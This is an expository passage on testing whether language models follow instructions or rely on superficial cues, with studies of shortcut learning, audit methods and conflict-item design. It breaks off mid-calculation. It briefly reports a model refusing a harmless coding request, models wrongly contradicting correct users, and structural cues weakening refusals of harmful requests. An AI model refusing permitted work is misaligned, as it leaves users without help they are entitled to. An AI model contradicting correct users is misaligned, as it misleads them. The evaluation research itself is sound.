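# How to tell whether a language model follows its instruction or a superficially similar cue

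## What it means to follow an instruction rather than a cue

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. People direct it by writing a prompt, which usually contains an instruction that states what the model is to do, including any rules, payoffs or conditions. A correct answer doesn't by itself show that the model acted on the instruction, because the model may only have produced the answer that usually goes with prompts of that kind. A model that answers by resemblance will go wrong whenever a familiar-looking task carries an unfamiliar condition. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and linguistics have built tests to tell whether a model is following the instruction or relying on resemblance.

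In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The usual explanation is that Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes one word, so that the cowboy leaves on Monday. This needs no explanation, since three days after Friday is Monday. A solver who still brings up the horse has responded to how the question looks. All nine language models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on riddles altered in this way than on the originals.

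### Instruction, cue and shortcut

A cue is any feature of the prompt that predicts an answer without being a valid reason for it under the instruction. In the altered riddle, the cues include the cowboy, the names of days and the closing question about how this is possible. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue, works on familiar tasks and fails when the cue and the instruction lead to different answers. An example is the rule "If the text looks like the cowboy riddle, answer with the horse."

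Whether a feature counts as a cue depends on the instruction. If the prompt had asked which famous riddle the text resembles, the model would have been right to use the resemblance. Later work on language models adopted the definition of a shortcut from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In that paper, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A tester therefore has to decide what would count as a valid reason before calling anything a shortcut.

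Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. All three also score well on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

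### Why right answers on familiar tasks do not separate the explanations

The argument is short enough to write down. For a test item $x$, let $i(x)$ be the answer the instruction calls for and $c(x)$ the answer the cue points to. Each answer the model gives should shift the odds between "it follows the instruction" and "it follows the cue" by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{follows the instruction})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{follows the cue})}.$$

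On familiar tasks, the instruction and the cue give the same answer, $i(x) = c(x)$, for almost every item. Both hypotheses then predict the same answer, so a correct one multiplies the odds between them by about 1, and even a thousand correct answers on such items leave the odds almost unchanged. Only a conflict item, on which $i(x) \neq c(x)$, changes the odds much. Real models are noisier than this, but a longer test of the same kind still does not help.

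Famous riddles are an extreme case because, as Fascendini and colleagues point out, their solutions circulate online with explanations of how to reach them. A model can therefore reproduce sound-looking reasoning from memory as well as the answer, so a tester learns little more by asking it to explain its answer to the original riddle.

### Why shortcuts form

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. For choosing a label or predicting the next word, the usual loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right answer. This loss depends only on $p$, not on how the network arrived at it. It also favours whatever works first, because the push that an example exerts on the network's score for the right answer is proportional to $1 - p$. If a cue alone brings $p$ to 0.99, the push is a fiftieth of what it was at 0.5, and learning the intended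 rule would barely reduce the loss on that example any further.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, measured how strongly one training set favoured a shortcut. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The shortcut would also give "entailment" for the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor", which doesn't follow from the premise.

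In MultiNLI, a standard training set for the task, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not. A network could fit those by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still keep the word-overlap rule. That leaves 128 examples from which it could learn that word order matters.

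More data does not reliably cure this, because many of the correlations hold in the real world. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. For language models, the corresponding regularity is how often a phrasing or a whole task appears in text. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a case with GPT-4, now an old model. The task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, a rule that is equally simple for every shift. GPT-4 scored 50% or more for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones, and below 3% for every other shift.

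Song and colleagues trace other shortcuts to later stages. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses, can add accidental correlations. So can the worked examples in a user's prompt, for example if every one with the answer "positive" mentions a country.

If nearly every text shaped like a riddle has a trick answer, expecting a trick is statistically sound, and one might object that the model is not at fault. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever we call the behavior, the model fails to check whether the content of the question calls for a trick. That reply is good enough for a tester. The objection does explain why these failures can coexist with high scores everywhere else, since the shortcut usually gives the right answer until someone changes the condition.

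### The work before 2025

The problem is older than language models. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish colours they can barely see. The rats were smelling the paint on the maze walls, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the experimenters controlled for smell.

In language research, much of the early evidence came from partial-input baselines, which are classifiers that receive too little of each item to do the task properly. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed for inference. It scored 67% on SNLI, the best-known dataset of the time, where always giving the most common label yields about 34%. On the two MultiNLI test sets it scored 54% and 52%, against 35% for the most common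 label.

The cues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the data. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one sentence for each label. To contradict the premise, they added a negation. To write a sentence that followed from the premise, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose, so a woman selling bamboo sticks was now selling them to provide for her family.

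Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. Their classifier beat the most-common-label baseline on six and matched it on the other four. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar giveaways in datasets that language models wrote. The hypothesis-only baseline is still in use, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

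A partial-input baseline shows that a dataset permits a shortcut, but not that a model given the whole item takes it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had got them right. The strongest full model they tried scored 93% on the SNLI items that the classifier could solve and 73% on those it could not. The gap suggests that the model relied heavily on giveaways in the hypothesis, but 73% is also far above the one-in-three rate expected from guessing, so the model was also using the premise.

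McCoy and colleagues tested the shortcut directly with conflict items. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In half of the pairs, relying on word overlap, or on one of two narrower versions of that rule, gives the wrong answer. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then the state of the art, mostly scored below 10% on that half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first.

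Superficial cues still misled larger models. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, appended an irrelevant truism containing a negative word, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. This leaves the right label unchanged, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. The methods carried over to newer models, but the figures are no guide to current failure rates, because those models have long since replaced every system in this history.

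### Three claims that a wrong answer can support

When a model gives the cue's answer on a conflict item, reports tend to shift between three claims about why: the model cannot do the task (inability), it can do the task but the cue prevails over the instruction (override), or its answer fits the instruction on an interpretation the tester did not have in mind (a different reading).

The distinction rests on an older one between competence and performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence. Millière and Rathkopf criticise them for overlooking that a model can also fail despite having competence,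 and so treating failure as evidence that it is missing.

The obvious check for inability is a capability control, a version of the item without the cue. If the model fails that too, the cue is not needed to explain the failure. The check is harder to get right than it sounds, because removing or reversing a cue can change the difficulty of the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?" Models did well on these puzzles but worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Two groups gave different explanations, both of which predict this drop. One concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. The other replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models of the time did badly without tools.

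The amount of computation also matters, because a model that answers at once may fail a problem it can solve when it first writes out intermediate steps. Fascendini and colleagues collected all their answers with extended reasoning switched off, so their results don't show how the same models would do if they could reason at length first.

In cases of *override*, the model has the capacity but something else determines its answer. The clearest demonstration Millière and Rathkopf cite comes from small networks trained on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock). Researchers who examined the inside of such a network found that it had learned a general method for the sums, but answers memorised earlier in training still interfered with its results on new ones. It took further training to remove the memorised answers.

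Recent work on large models provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *BrainBench* (2026) contains questions in which a destination is close enough that walking seems sensible, but the errand requires the car to be there, as a car wash does. It attributes models' errors on these questions to giving the answer that fits most similar-sounding situations, even though the models know that a car wash needs a car. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) groups such errors with other findings in which a model's internal state carries information that its output does not reflect.

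A right answer on a conflict item is good evidence only if the same model also answers correctly when the conflict is removed. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested 14 models on 142 prompts in which a hidden constraint made the obvious answer wrong, and then on rewritten versions without the constraint, where the obvious answer was correct. Eleven of the 14 did worse on the rewritten versions. Some of the earlier successes therefore probably came from a habit of assuming that there is a catch, which is another shortcut.

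A model may fail a test item because it reads the question differently from how the tester meant it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording confuses her. The altered cowboy riddle is somewhat ambiguous in this way. "How is that possible?" implies that something needs explaining, and a horse called Friday is consistent with a departure on Monday, though the explanation is unnecessary. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to allow one answer per item, but while scoring they found that some altered riddles also had a valid trick answer, so they reported results under a more permissive key as well. The gap between original and altered riddles remained under both keys.

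McCoy and colleagues dealt with a similar ambiguity in advance. If the judge helped the actor, one can defensibly say that "the actor helped the judge" contradicts that or that it is left open. They therefore merged the two labels, contradiction and neutral, into "non-entailment" and penalised neither answer.

The claims predict different results once the tester varies the item:

| Claim | Same task without the cue | Conflict item | Conflict item with clearer wording |
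|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Override | Right | The cue's answer | Often still the cue's answer |
| Different reading | Right | An answer valid on another reading | Right |

The last column is the least reliable because clearer wording also makes the instruction more prominent relative to the cue. If a model recovers after rewording, the cue may have been overriding the instruction all along. The claims can also be true at the same time. A model that only partly understands a task is more likely to rely on a cue, and its errors will then look like inability on hard items and override on easy ones.

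### Concepts from training and scoring

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. McCoy and colleagues took a BERT model trained on general text and fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, which contains the word-overlap regularity, before testing it. Fine-tuning can thus introduce a shortcut, or weaken one if the examples are different. Because it changes the weights, a result for the fine-tuned model may not hold for the original.

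Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores a model by the probabilities it gave to the choices actually made. Over $N$ choices $y_1, \dots, y_N$ it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n),$$

and lower is better. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Giving 0.9 to the actual choice scores 0.11 on that item, and giving it 0.01 scores 4.61, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. NLL registers shifts in confidence that accuracy misses. Like accuracy, it is blind to how the model arrived at its probabilities, which is why it could become the disputed measure in the argument over Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict human choices.

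### Concepts from interpretability

Some later experiments examine the model's internal processing. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for examining and altering this processing.

For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which serves as its running internal state. This is the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

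$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{feed-forward}(\ldots),$$

where $x^{l}$ is the state on entering layer $l$ and the feed-forward part processes each token's state separately. Because the layers add to the state and do not replace it, a researcher can ask what each one contributed to the final answer.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on (in most language models, the token itself and those before it) and copies in information from each in proportion to its weight. In the cowboy riddle, attention lets the word "Monday" affect what the model writes at the end. A large weight on "Monday" shows that information could flow from that word, but not that the answer depended on it, since later layers may cancel the contribution.

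A probe is a small, usually very simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off the model's internal state, such as whether the cowboy leaves on the same day of the week he arrived. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. Zhang and colleagues stress that the model may still not use it, and that a probe can sometimes learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. This matters for claims of override, which require that the information is present and that the cue prevails over it.

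The logit lens needs no extra training. It takes the state at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final state into probabilities for the next word. The researcher can then see whether "horse" or "Monday" is more probable at each layer and where that changes. The method relies on middle layers encoding information in the same way as the last one, which is only approximately true.

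Activation patching tests for cause and effect. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say the original and the altered riddle, saves an internal value from one run and inserts it at the same place in the other. If the answer switches, that value carried something the answer depended on. Patching supports much stronger conclusions than a probe or the logit lens, but it takes more work because each location needs its own run. The inserted value can also put the model into a state that would never arise normally, and the findings are established only for the pair of prompts compared.

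Steering uses a similar intervention to change behaviour. A common method is to average the internal states over prompts that produce a certain behaviour, subtract the average over prompts that produce the opposite, and add a multiple of the resulting direction while the model runs. In principle, this could push a model towards the stated condition and away from the familiar answer. It works well only if the direction is reasonably separate from everything else the model encodes; otherwise, it changes other behaviour too.

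## Finding the surface features that training and test tasks share

To build a conflict item, a tester has to know which cue to set against the instruction, so the first step is to list the features of the prompt, other than the instruction, that could predict the answer. A feature belongs on the list if it was associated with particular answers in training and also appears in the test.

### A working inventory

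Most known cues fall under one of six headings:

- Wording and named entities. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sometimes answers in computer code that nobody requested when a prompt contains formal words such as "elucidate". Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in its training data come from a single coding dataset. Names can work the same way: *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) suggests that a model may favour the option "Albert Einstein" because it is so often correct.
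- Sentence structure. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject a false premise, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" When a question has this form, Tülu 3 also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.
- Subject area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for help with PHP code that mentioned invoices and vouchers, apparently because the request looked like financial fraud.
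- Answer format and option order. Murray and colleagues laid out logic questions like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for "YES" or "NO". The new questions didn't ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Order matters in multiple-choice tests, where a model that favours the first option will look competent if the first option is often right.
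- Worked examples in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues added three examples from MultiNLI, the inference dataset in which word overlap usually means entailment. On pairs where that shortcut gives the wrong answer, the accuracy of LLaMA2-Chat-70B fell from 41% to 4%, while GPT-4 hardly changed.
- Earlier choices in a sequence. A model can often predict a person's next choice by continuing the pattern of previous ones, a possibility that matters for Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments behind Centaur.

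Several of these features usually occur together. Questions about where a city is tend to share both a subject and a sentence form, so ordinary test questions can't show which of the two a model responds to.

### Sentence structure and subject area

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) separated sentence structure from meaning. They describe structure by syntactic templates, which are frequently recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. The meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template, and a model in their study still answered "France".

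A template $\tau$ can become a cue for a subject area $d$ if it is much more common there than in the training data as a whole:

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau).$$

If the answer to nearly every question of the form "Where is X located?" is a country, a model can learn to answer such questions with a country without using the meaning of the words.

To isolate the effect, Shaib and colleagues built a training set in which they controlled which sentence structure went with which subject area. They took pairs such as Paris and France from T-REx, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and treated each type of relation, such as country, occupation or genre, as a subject area. Each relation had its own template, with a different structure but equally vague wording, so that a sentence's meaning gave little hint of the relation. For the country relation, one sentence was "Paris is generally understood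 to have a fundamental association with France". The set contained 21,606 examples from 17 relations.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, another open model, on this set. They used three sizes (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), each in a base version and a version already trained to follow instructions. They then asked the models to complete the pairs, using either the relation's own template or one borrowed from another relation, and varied the wording as well. The largest instruction-trained model scored as follows:

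| Wording of the prompt | Relation's own template | Borrowed template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

When the training wording appeared in a template borrowed from another relation, accuracy fell by an average of 51 percentage points across the six models. Larger models and models with earlier instruction training still showed the drop. In the relation's own template, accuracy with synonyms was almost as high as with the training wording itself, so the models had not simply memorised the training sentences.

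The antonym scores are weaker evidence than they appear for Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that structure can override meaning. In the antonym version of the country sentence, Paris is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" with France, and lacking a detachment is close to having an association. Random-word nonsense like "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" also mostly failed to produce the right answer in the controlled experiment. Neither point affects the large drop with borrowed templates.

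The different wordings help to distinguish reliance on a structural cue from memorisation. A model that has memorised the pair will answer correctly on every version of the prompt, even when the sentence is nonsense. If it has memorised whole prompts, it will succeed only on the exact training wording. If it relies on particular words, it should still succeed with synonyms but fail with antonyms or random words. If it relies on a structural cue, it should do well with synonyms, antonyms and random words in the familiar template, and badly in a borrowed one. The OLMo-2 results fit this last pattern, except that scores on random words are low.

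Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FLAN, a collection that uses fixed templates to turn existing datasets into instructions. They counted a template as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if not. They then reworded the templates with synonyms. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 84% and 81% on an inference task, which they read as a sign of memorised answers.

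This way of sorting templates weakens the comparison, because a model that has just failed on a template is likely to fail again after a light rewording, whatever caused the first failure. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FLAN. They did not test any reasoning models. They also found that associations between structure and subject can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

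### Task words in instruction templates

Templates like FLAN's create a second kind of cue because each task has its own vocabulary, such as "translate" for translation, or "article" and "summary" for news. *Superfluous Instruction* (Suzuki, Sakai et al., 2025) tested whether such words affect a model when they add nothing to the task.

They first ranked the words in the templates by a standard measure, TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one task and absent from most others:

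$$\text{tfidf}(t, d) = \text{tf}(t, d)\left(\log\frac{|D|}{\text{df}(t)} + 1\right).$$

Here $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the fraction of words in task $d$'s templates that are $t$, $|D|$ is the number of tasks, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of tasks whose templates contain $t$. They summed each word's scores over the tasks, divided the sum by $\text{df}(t)$ and discarded rare words. They then took eight top-ranked nouns, including "questions", "answers", "hypotheses" and "summaries".

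The test instruction was "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". The last four words are superfluous, since an answer shouldn't include unrelated text anyway. Suzuki and colleagues replaced "text" with each of the eight nouns and "unrelated" with each of ten near-equivalents, which gave 80 instructions. They tested these on three models trained on FLAN: FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion) and FLAN-UL2 (20 billion). The test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of 23 difficult tasks. Neither was part of the models' instruction training.

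| Model and test | Plain instruction | With phrase, "text" | With phrase, task words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL, MMLU | 47.1% | 46.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XL, BBH | 33.7% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, MMLU | 52.5% | 49.1% | 46.9% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, BBH | 41.0% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| FLAN-UL2, MMLU | 53.1% | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| FLAN-UL2, BBH | 34.5% | 20.9% | 16.7% |

The effect of the task words is the difference between the last two columns. It is large only for FLAN-UL2 on MMLU. On BBH, adding any such phrase caused much of the drop in performance, so a tester who compared only the plain instruction with the task-word version would have wrongly blamed the task words.

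The effect also varied widely between words. "Questions" lowered FLAN-UL2's MMLU score by 35 points and "answers" by about 1, though both ranked high. As a control, Suzuki and colleagues used seven nouns from the bottom of the ranking, such as "opinions" and "messages". These lowered FLAN-UL2's score by about 4 points on average, compared with 16 for the high-ranking nouns, but "terms" lowered it by 15 and "definitions" by 9. The researchers point out that "definitions" is common in a later version of the FLAN templates, which they had not counted. Such a ranking is a fair guide to where to look, as long as it covers the data the model was actually trained on.

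One case shows how a word can trigger an answer format learned in training. In the FLAN training data, "plausible" appears in the templates of a multiple-choice task. A BBH task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the correct answer is yes or no. FLAN-T5 XXL often answered "(II)" instead. Its score rose when the prompt included a superfluous phrase, presumably because the phrase made the prompt look less like the multiple-choice task.

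### Searching when the training data are available

With the data in hand, the basic method is to count which features of prompts occur together with which features of responses. Raw counts favour features that are common everywhere, so it helps to compare them with chance. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use normalised pointwise mutual information:

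$$\text{NPMI}(i, j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}.$$

This is 0 if features $i$ and $j$ occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if neither occurs without the other.

Counting words in this way misses features such as tone or layout, so Jiang and colleagues pass each text through a language model and extract the text's features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that represents the model's internal state as a few active entries from a large dictionary, where each entry tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then look for pairs of entries with high NPMI but unrelated labels, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

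In a sample of 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's training data, the method linked mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) in the prompt to "hope" in the response. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", in the answers to mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues then tested Tülu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. It sometimes used the phrase even in answers to coding questions, if they had several parts and featured a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares Tülu 3's base model, never used it.

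Murray and colleagues work backwards from a failure that someone has already noticed. Their tool, TURF, has a language model describe every training prompt and every training response in ten short phrases each. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. Pick out the feature of the bad response that makes it bad, such as unrequested code.
2. Find the 1,000 descriptions of training responses most similar to that feature.
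3. Count which prompt features go with those responses, and report the one that is most frequent among them and also present in the failing prompt.

For the unrequested code, the reported cue was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with 831 hits out of 1,000. Such a match is only a correlation, but for the questions about inventions, Murray and colleagues also retrained the model on altered data. Removing examples that reject false inventions, or adding examples that accept true ones, made the model reject fewer true facts.

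Partial-input classifiers, which early work on inference datasets used, need labelled examples of the task but not the model's training data. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so prompting alone can miss much of the information about the answer that the options contain.

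The information withheld from the classifier determines which cues it can find. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of questions about medical images, uses one classifier that is given only the options and some information about their source, and another that is given the question and the options but not the image. To test instruction following, the classifier would get everything except the instruction.

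A model that scores well without seeing the question may have worked out the question from the answer options rather than relied on a crude giveaway in them. *BenchMarker* (2026) checks for this by asking the model to guess both the missing question and the answer, then using a model to compare the guessed question with the original. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both superficial shortcuts and more legitimate strategies in the written reasoning of models that saw only the options.

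Removing one cue can also leave or create another, so it helps to rerun the audit after every repair. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older dataset, HellaSwag, chosen partly to reduce the problem of answers that can be guessed from the options. But the classifier of Chandak and colleagues scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. *CausalFlip* (2026), a test of causal judgement, paired similar questions that have opposite answers, but found that models could still exploit the phrasing. It then added a second set of phrasings and balanced it against the causal structures.

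### Searching without the training data

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so testers cannot compare it with the test tasks directly. They can instead keep the task the same, change one feature of the prompt at a time and see whether the answers change. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) contains a typical set of rewordings for multiple-choice questions, from "Please answer the following question" to "Treat this like a multiple-choice exam". Some of its versions also demand a single letter as the answer, which changes the format as well as the wording. To identify the cue, a tester has to vary the two separately.

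Trying features by hand finds only the cues that someone thought of. Murray and colleagues automated the search with a second tool, SURF, which needs no access to a model's data or internals. The user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF draws up to five features from a long list ("the query is in Russian"), has one model write a prompt that combines them, sends it to the model under test and has a judge model score the failure from 0 to 100. Features that appear in high-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round:

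$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th prompt among the best so far and $A_j$ is the set of features that went into it.

Murray and colleagues' search found unwarranted contradictions in all seven models they tried. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Of the 75 prompts the search returned for that model, 52% produced such a failure. Because the search selects for failures, this percentage doesn't estimate how often users would meet the problem. In most of the experiments, reworded versions of the prompts still failed tens of percent of the time, so the failures weren't one-off accidents. The list of features came from Tülu 3's training prompts, so the search may miss cues that don't appear in them.

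A model may also have seen a whole test item in training. A tester can give it the first half of a published item and see whether it supplies the rest word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the model may have retained the answer without the exact text. *Artifacts or Abduction* ran a memorisation check on models that did well when shown only the answer options. Its prompts only once beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, and then barely, so memorisation of the test sets was an unlikely explanation for the models' success.

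### What a model could use and what it does use

Audits of data can miss cues. For example, a classifier that is given only the hypothesis of an inference item cannot detect word overlap between the hypothesis and the premise, so a low score doesn't show that the dataset is free of cues.

A high score from a partial-input classifier also doesn't prove that a full model ignores the context. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, a language model of BERT's generation. They picked items that a simple word-based classifier or a partial-input classifier had answered correctly, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. In one item, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks the ox through a green field. In the new premise,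 the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. On 600 such items, RoBERTa mostly scored between 75% and 90%, so it was using the context, but it scored only 42% on items that changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs".

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) reported a similar result for larger models. The study tested 12 models on 820 questions assembled to detect reliance on giveaways in the answer options, and none showed such reliance when it could also see the question. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets than Srikanth and Rudinger had, and found that some models trained on full inputs rely on partial-input cues. Whether they do depends on the task and the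 data, so a tester has to check each suspected cue on the specific model and task.

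## Designing a test in which the instruction and the cue give different answers

Once a tester suspects a cue, the next step is to build conflict items for it, but these can mislead on their own. If a tester asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a model that accounts for the car having to be there answers "drive", but so does a model that always gives the cautious answer. *The Model Says Walk* points out that the two models give different answers only when the errand doesn't need the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash.

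It therefore helps to write down, before running anything, what each rival rule would answer on each version of an item.

### Building the versions of an item

In an invented example, the instruction is to choose the bag of rice with the lowest price per kilogram from four bags of different sizes and prices. The right answer is bag B. The suspected cue is a "best value" label, which the tester can put on any bag.

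| Version | Label | Answer from the instruction | Answer from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned item | "Best value" on B | B | B |
| Conflict item | "Best value" on C | B | C |
| Capability control | None | B | None |
| Irrelevant label | "New packaging" on C | B | None |
| Reworded conflict item | "Best value" on C, "Which bag costs least per kilogram?" | B | C |

The aligned item shows how well the model does when the label helps. The conflict item should differ from it only in the position of the label. Four options are better than two, because with two, every wrong answer on a conflict item is the one the cue suggests, so arithmetic errors would be counted as cue following.

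The capability control is straightforward here because removing a label leaves the arithmetic as hard as before, but it is harder to build when the tester has to change a fact in the task. In the first benchmark in *The Model Says Walk*, the versions with and without the hidden constraint differed by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs met the researchers' later standard for a minimal edit. The researchers then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios whose two versions differ by a few words at most. In one scenario, replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp reverses the sensible choice.

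CORE-100 also has an equivalent of the irrelevant label. One version states the constraint ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"), and another adds a clause of similar length about the couch's grey fabric cover. The fabric clause changed the models' scores by at most 0.023 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gains from stating the constraint, which reached 0.16 for one model, therefore came from its content, not the extra words.

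Rewording the instruction tests whether the result depends on one phrasing. Each rewording has to keep the same right answer and all the information needed to reach it.

If the instruction had been "pick the best deal", a person might reasonably trust the label, and choosing C would not be a clear mistake. When an instruction allows two readings, or is misleading and people may not take it literally, the tester needs human answers to the same items. For CORE-100, five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. A scenario stayed in only if at least four of the five agreed on the action. The researchers fixed the final items before querying any model, so they could not pick the ones that models failed. The raters chose the action that the constraint requires in 96.5% of judgments when the constraint applied and 9.8% when it did not.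 These figures somewhat overstate human accuracy, because the same ratings decided which scenarios stayed in.

### A worked calculation

Suppose a model answers 100 such rice questions in each version. Without a label, it answers 88 correctly. On the conflict versions of those 88, it gives the label's answer 26 times.

| Items | Right when aligned | Right on conflict item | Label's answer on conflict item | Other wrong answer on conflict item |
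|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 solved without a label | 87 | 57 | 26 | 5 |
| 12 not solved without a label | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| All 100 | 96 | 58 | 35 | 7 |

Cue following is $\hat{p} = 26/88$, or about 30%. The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.295 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.295 \times 0.705}{88}},$$

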